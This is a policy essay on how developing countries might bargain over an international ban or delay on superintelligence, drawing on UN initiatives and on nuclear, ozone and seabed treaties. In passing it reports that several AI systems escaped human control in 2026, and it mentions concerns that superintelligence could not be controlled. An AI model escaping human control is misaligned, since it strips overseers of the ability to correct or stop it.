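People who fear a monopoly on superintelligence can reach opposite conclusions about a ban. Some support one because it would stop anyone from building superintelligence and controlling it alone. But a ban could also hold poorer countries back. If it stopped new training but let companies keep their existing models, the United States and China would keep their lead, and other countries would have agreed not to train models that could challenge it.

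A slower schedule is another possible response, if it gives other countries time to catch up. Plan A projects that the United States and China will together have 55 per cent of the world's compute in 2040, leaving 45 per cent for everyone else, including Europe, compared with about 18 per cent today. Without a deal like Plan A's, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share of countries outside the United States, China and Europe at about 11 per cent by around 2030. But Plan A doesn't guarantee that the poorest countries would get much of the 45 per cent. Slowing down without sharing chips or research would only prolong the present order.

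Others want open access, in which companies publish their models for anyone to run and modify. This would be the fastest way to help Brazil or Nigeria. But it would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and if AI could escape human control, having more people build it would make disaster more likely. Open access therefore appeals most to people who fear American or Chinese domination more than they fear the technology.

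### African critiques of the goal

Some African scholars question whether superintelligence is desirable, even for countries that could share it. An article from the Global Center on AI Governance, which runs an African research programme on AI, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to the "development" that President Truman promoted after the Second World War. Truman called poorer countries underdeveloped and prescribed Western science and greater production. According to the article, this made Africans dependent on the West while outsiders kept extracting the continent's resources.

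The article argues that AI repeats the pattern. Africa already takes part in the industry, but mostly through jobs that are tedious, badly paid or harmful. Congolese children mine minerals for digital devices, and Kenyan workers label data. A more intelligent machine would not change this by itself.

The article also raises the question of whose intelligence superintelligence is supposed to exceed. In Zambia, for example, people's idea of intelligence includes social responsibility as well as mental ability. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi similarly contrasts the Western habit of defining a person by the capacity to reason with ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, a machine could outscore everyone on tests of reasoning and still lack much of what makes someone wise.

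Companies choose the tasks on which they measure progress, so they could announce superintelligence after testing little besides mathematics, programming and science. They could do so even if the machine lacked social wisdom, in which case it arguably would not be superintelligence, because it would not outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

The critique does not show that Africans would be wrong to want cheap power or better medicine. The article itself cites Sally Matthews, who thinks critics of development must also take seriously the many Africans who want materially comfortable lives. The critique's strongest point is that money spent on reaching superintelligence cannot also be spent on clinics, or on AI that works in African languages.

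### What the surveys can tell us

People in developing countries generally seem more positive about AI than people in rich ones. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos poll of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Earlier surveys cited by Abungu and colleagues found a similar pattern. In a 2023 study by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in Western countries, although Brazilians' trust in AI was much higher than their understanding of it.

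Abungu and colleagues treat this trust as a weakness that AI could exploit. It may also be reasonable, because someone who lives hours from the nearest doctor has more to gain from a medical chatbot than someone who lives near a clinic.

The surveys are less informative about poorer countries than about rich ones. Ipsos interviews most respondents online and has long cautioned that its samples in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Surveys of this kind also tend to leave out the poorest countries. If 27 per cent of a country's people were online and 70 per cent of those were excited about AI, the national figure could be anywhere from 19 to 92 per cent, depending on the views of people offline.

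These surveys also mainly cover AI that people already use. Someone can be excited about a translation app and still oppose superintelligence, so none of the surveys shows what most people in the Global South think about banning superintelligence or setting a date for it.

### Which interests favour which aim

| Interest | Aim it favours | Who has most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a global catastrophe | Prevention, or scheduling with a very strict condition | Everyone |
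| Medicine and growth that only superintelligence could provide | Scheduling, if the gains would be shared | People who are poor or ill |
| Time to build a domestic AI industry | Scheduling, if chips and research spread during the delay | India, and to a lesser extent Brazil |
| Avoiding a foreign monopoly | Either, depending on the terms | India and Brazil |
| Keeping jobs that depend on cheap labour | Indifferent, unless the rules also limit weaker AI | India, Kenya and Nigeria |
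| Cheap access to existing AI | Indifferent, if existing models stay available | Kenya, Nigeria and small low-income states |
| A different idea of progress | Prevention, or spending the money on other things | Communities whose knowledge AI ignores |

Of these countries, India has the strongest reason to prefer a schedule. It might be able to build advanced AI by 2040, which a permanent ban would rule out. But permission to build would be of little use to India if it still had only 1.6 per cent of the world's compute, so its support should depend on whether that share grows during the delay.

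Burundi would give up much less by supporting a permanent ban, because it could not build superintelligence anyway. Its main loss would be a possible share of the benefits, which nobody has yet promised it. Kenya and Nigeria are in between. Their young workforces need jobs long before 2040, so a treaty that dealt only with superintelligence would not address their most urgent problem.

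## How could Global South governments help design the regime?

Countries such as Kenya and Burundi have no frontier laboratories, so they can shape a deal on superintelligence only if the countries that do have them need something from them, or if enough other governments join them. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that countries other than the United States and China currently have little influence over how AI is developed or regulated.

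Since 2025, governments have begun at least five efforts to reach agreement on AI that include Global South countries. None has put the question of whether to build superintelligence on its agenda.

### Where the talks stand

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask companies to accept independent safety tests and governments to coordinate their standards. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

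Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Many reports said 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed, but no other African country did, and neither did any country in Latin America or South Asia. The United States, China, India, Britain and France did not sign. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

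DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul* points out that the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down. Under their wording about thresholds, governments would meet after a company had crossed one, which could be too late if the threshold were superintelligence. But they also write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". If Aguirre is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, that requirement rules out building one. A Kenyan diplomat could raise the question of whether to build superintelligence just by asking the other signatories what they meant by that sentence.

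AI had become a major topic at that week's UN General Assembly after several systems escaped human control, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call, but it is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). President Trump rejected any international governance of AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, asks governments to go further by licensing AI companies, shutting unsafe ones out of their markets and halting work on AI that improves itself. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international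 body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compares the panel to the UN's climate panel. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, so Burundi has as much right to speak there as the United States. But neither body can make rules, and the Assembly restricted both to civilian uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel could one day help judge whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, but governments have not given it that task.

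Also in February 2026, India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi, the first in the Global South. Nearly 90 countries and organisations signed its declaration, including the United States and China. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026) complains that the declaration's programmes are all voluntary, that it has no provision for technology transfer, and that it never mentions developing countries. The declaration is about spreading AI's benefits and does not address whether some kinds of AI should exist.

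China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. About a year later, China's top diplomat said Beijing was "accelerating" the organization's creation, Semafor reported. Its stated purposes are development and cooperation, so it too leaves out the question of whether to build superintelligence. But China could use it to consult developing countries before signing any agreement with Washington.

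Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Like the Finnish call, this could imply a ban on superintelligence, but the compact's topics do not include one. India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20, though membership does not guarantee an invitation to its summits. In November 2025 President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Florida.

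### Should the great powers go first?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China would agree first and other countries would join later. The two powers would need the others to join, because a country outside the treaty could host AI researchers and unmonitored chips. But countries that joined would have to accept the restrictions at once and would initially have no vote on when to lift them.

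Plan A also begins with the United States and China. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」* (2026), most of the world's countries have joined them in a "Consortium" by 2030, and some of the chips and robot factories go to third countries. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. They have to confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

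Guaranteed access could be very valuable. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) calls the effect on other countries "mere collateral damage".

The share of the wealth is much vaguer. Astral Codex Ten puts the American citizen's dividend at $1.6 million a person in 2035 and gives no figure for anyone else. For 340 million Americans, that would total about $540 trillion a year. One per cent of that would give everyone outside the United States and China about $840 each, more than three times Burundi's present income per person. This growth may never happen, but if it did, even a tiny percentage written into the treaty could matter more to Burundi than any of the treaty's other terms.

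The rules on growth matter too. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, Consortium countries limit their production of robots and chips to fourfold growth a year. If that limit applied to each country separately, the United States could keep about 45 times as much compute as India. If caps were based on population instead, the scenario's 2032 cap of 5 billion H100-equivalent chips for the United States would allow India more than 20 billion. The essay predicts that dividing the caps will be the hardest part of the deal even for Washington and Beijing, because no formula stands out as fair to both.

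Séb Krier quotes Plan A as saying that it is "surprisingly easy" to get the rest of the world to support a slowdown. The reasoning is that people in other countries expect AGI to take their jobs, make one country's dominance permanent or kill everyone, so they have little to lose by waiting. Krier replies that many governments will believe in better outcomes. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that these were never meant to be the only possibilities, and that the plan was written to make a better outcome more likely. This corrects a misreading, but it does not show that support would be easy to win.

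Events in 2026 suggest that it would be hard. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), in June 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity organised through Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supplies needed to build AI. In September only 20 countries initially backed the Finnish call, even though it didn't request a slowdown. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Finnish call offers countries nothing, while Pax Silica offers its members business. Plan A would also offer countries a great deal.

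Other governments might also sign because the United States and China could together cut off their supply of chips. Getting signatures this way would be easy in some respects, but a government that signed under pressure would have less reason to report a hidden data centre. Larsen concedes that the group knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI.

### Should a broad coalition go first?

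Many governments could instead write the rule themselves and then invite the countries that build AI to join. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would prohibit AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until developers could make it safe enough. A core group could adopt this rule first, and it would eventually apply to every country. Negotiators would therefore begin by discussing whether to build such AI.

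Stubb supports such coalitions. In a speech covered by Calea Europeană's *Stubb pledează la ONU pentru "plurilateralism"*, he recommended temporary alliances when wider cooperation fails, provided they support the UN and don't replace it. At the New Delhi summit, the researcher Bella Wilkinson argued that universal consensus was out of reach but that coalitions could agree on particular priorities, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026).

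Global South governments already have AI policy work to build on. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) examined 327 AI policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groups, and concluded that the usual account of a race between two powers misrepresents how governments make AI policy.

A coalition can turn out small, though. At a February 2026 summit in Spain on military AI, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

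A coalition can also leave out the Global South. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes nine founding members, all rich countries. Other countries would receive shares in the project if they were in good standing and lose all trade in AI if they were not. A country's votes would depend on how much of the project it owned. Kenya might profit from AGI under this scheme, but the founding members would already have decided to build it.

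### Two nuclear treaties

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a great-power deal that other countries join later. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting. Countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons also accepted inspections to check that they weren't building them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promised to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. But the treaty set no deadline for disarmament and included no inspections to verify it.

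The countries without nuclear weapons did win one useful concession, which was that the treaty would run for 25 years before a majority of its members decided whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. At the 1995 conference, Indonesia and several other developing countries wanted fixed periods, so that the nuclear powers would have to earn each renewal. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, helped arrange a compromise. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, and in exchange the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

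One of the goals was a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the treaty on time, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The Middle East still has no such zone. The countries without nuclear weapons had given up their one chance to withhold renewal in exchange for promises they could not enforce.

Their threat had been weak anyway, since most of them would have been less safe if the treaty had lapsed and their neighbours had started building bombs. Poorer countries would have the same problem if they could punish a broken promise only by ending a ban on superintelligence. They would need a penalty that fell on the countries with AI laboratories, such as a tighter cap on training runs until the promised money arrived.

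By 2016 many countries had lost patience with the nuclear powers. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers had no veto, to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the text in 2017 after only about four weeks of meetings. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members.

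No nuclear power has joined the treaty, and no government has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope to make the weapons shameful, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. A similar ban on superintelligence might do better, since no country would have to give up something it already had. But stigma works slowly, and it might not worry a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting power over its critics.

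### Ozone and the seabed

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a much more encouraging precedent. It began with a few dozen countries and now includes every member of the United Nations. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply.

China and India still stayed out because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, and both joined within about two years. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group.

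A grace period could apply to the regime's lesser rules. For example, universities in Brazil might keep research clusters above MIRI's limit of 16 H100 chips for several years while the fund paid to bring them under inspection. The ban on superintelligence itself could have no grace period, because it would fail if Brazil could build superintelligence ten years after everyone else had stopped.

The money would be small by the industry's standards. Governments agreed on $965 million for the ozone fund for 2024 to 2026. A 1 per cent levy on Meta's planned AI spending in 2026 alone would raise at least $1.15 billion. Persuading companies to accept the ban would be harder, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, while AI companies might see nothing comparable to sell.

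The rules for the deep seabed show the risk of promising too much without the participation of the country that has the technology. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Two years later the General Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to call for a halt to mining there until an international system existed.

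The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made Pardo's principle law. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, and an international authority would reserve one for itself or for developing countries. Mining companies also had to make their technology available to the authority on commercial terms.

The United States refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 1994 negotiators changed its seabed mining rules to attract the industrial countries, dropping compulsory technology transfer and letting small groups of those countries block the International Seabed Authority's decisions. The United States still has not joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law.

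The reserved sites survived the rewriting. A similar rule for AI might require a company licensed to run 100,000 chips to set aside 10,000 for developing countries. But common heritage is a principle for sharing a resource that people intend to exploit. Governments that applied it to superintelligence would probably end up discussing who would benefit and when, unless they also kept something like the halt of 1969.

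### What can poorer countries bargain with?

Minerals provide less bargaining power than they seem to. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and prices jumped after it suspended exports in February 2025, but chipmakers need very little cobalt. China gained more in 2025 by restricting rare earths, because it both mines and refines most of them.

Suppliers would also have to act together, but many are making separate deals. Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* reports that India joined Pax Silica, which covers minerals, chips, energy and data centres, at the New Delhi summit. According to CircleID, Brazil may end up isolated.

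Countries with spare land and electricity can charge for hosting data centres, though companies can usually build elsewhere. Under Plan A, the hosts could ask for more. Mongolia, for example, could demand compensation, evacuation plans and some of the computing capacity before agreeing to host American data centres that China is meant to be able to destroy.

Large markets offer more leverage. According to PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, which together have about 2.4 billion people, admit only AI companies that pass common safety tests. This would put pressure on companies that need revenue, but less so as superintelligence approached, since a company that expected to have one within months might be willing to give up the sales.

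Smaller countries can follow Chatham House's advice to governments to find one or two niches in the AI supply chain where they are strong and use them to negotiate guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. They may also get better terms because China, India and the Gulf states now offer alternatives to American technology, as Dhanani (2026) describes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*.

Developing countries also have the votes to act through the UN General Assembly, where the Group of 77's 134 members make up more than two-thirds of the membership. The Assembly cannot order anyone to stop building AI, but it can start treaty negotiations and ask the International Court of Justice for advice. Vanuatu led a campaign for such a request on climate change, and in July 2025 the court advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

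A coalition could ask the court whether a government breaks international law by letting a company build superintelligence that might kill people in other countries. The court's opinion would not be binding and might disappoint the countries that asked for it. But it would be about whether to build superintelligence, and neither Washington nor Beijing could veto the request.

The cooperation of Global South governments would become more valuable the longer a ban lasted. If better training methods made smaller clusters dangerous, as Miotti expects, inspectors would need access to data centres in Lagos and Jakarta too. These governments would therefore do well to insist on renegotiating the benefits every few years, while the ban stayed in force.

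### Votes, money and access

The table shows how three voting rules would divide power over lifting a ban. The first rule uses Epoch AI's estimates of where AI compute has gone since 2022.

| Votes in proportion to | United States | China | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 72% | 10% | 1.6% | Almost 0 |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | 0.7% |
| One vote per UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

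If votes followed compute, the United States could lift the ban alone. Under either of the other rules, Washington would probably refuse to sign.

The ozone fund's double majority is a possible compromise. Under a similar rule, lifting the ban would require a majority of the countries with frontier laboratories and a majority of seven countries without them. The countries with laboratories could not lift the ban alone, and no single poor country could block the decision forever.

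They would, however, need to win over only four of the seven, perhaps with aid. Critics accused Japan of buying votes this way at the whaling commission. Buying votes would be harder if lifting the ban required the consent of countries with at least half of the people who live outside the United States and China. India has just under a quarter of them, so it would have a lot of influence but no veto. This rule would also come closer to Toby Ord's standard, the consent of half of humanity.

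A treaty could use weighted votes for routine matters such as inspection schedules and reserve the wider vote for lifting the ban, because that is the one decision that might be irreversible.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning define benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. They find three main reasons for it: to help poorer countries grow, to help them control their own technology, and to win allies. A government that mainly wants allies may prefer benefits it can withdraw. Kenya should therefore ask for a rule that no country can cut off Kenya's access to existing models without the treaty body's approval.

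The way poor countries are paid could affect whether they want superintelligence. If Kenya would receive a share of the profits only after someone built superintelligence, it would have a reason to vote to lift the ban. If a fund paid Kenya every year that the ban lasted, it would have a reason to keep the ban even after scientists had shown that superintelligence was safe. A levy on the AI that companies already sell could pay Kenya whether or not the ban continued, which would leave it freer to vote on the evidence.

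### Is there time to ask everyone?

The Law of the Sea negotiations began in 1973 and finished in 1982, and the convention took effect in 1994. A superintelligence treaty that started in 2027 and took as long would take effect in 2048, about two decades after Kokotajlo's estimated date for the full automation of AI research.

The number of countries only partly explains why treaty talks are slow. More than 120 countries agreed on the ban on nuclear weapons within weeks, because most of those that opposed it stayed away. Talks take longest when they include both the countries that would have to give something up and the countries that want them to. A treaty between the United States and China could be slow for the same reason, even if no other country took part.

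The two powers could avoid much of the delay by starting the restraint themselves and letting other countries help decide when to end it. They could freeze the largest training runs in a short agreement and promise not to lift the freeze until a wider council had been set up and had approved. Negotiations over votes, funds and access could then take years without delaying the freeze. Members of the Montreal Protocol similarly added its fund three years after the original deal.

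The promise of a vote on lifting the freeze would have to be in the first agreement. Once the United States and China had a working deal, they would have little reason to share control of it, and other countries could wait as long as they have waited for nuclear disarmament. The two powers might well refuse, because they would be giving countries like India or Brazil a say over their most valuable technology. They would find it easier to accept if they expected the freeze to last a long time anyway. If superintelligence did turn out to be safe, giving more countries a vote could also delay any cures it might bring.

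Developing countries can start drafting without waiting for the United States and China. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to have enforceable limits on AI in operation by the end of 2026, according to Transformer. Governments look certain to miss that deadline. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on their own limits before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. If an accident then frightened Washington and Beijing into negotiating, a text that already gave other countries a vote on lifting the ban would be much harder to ignore than a request to join the talks.
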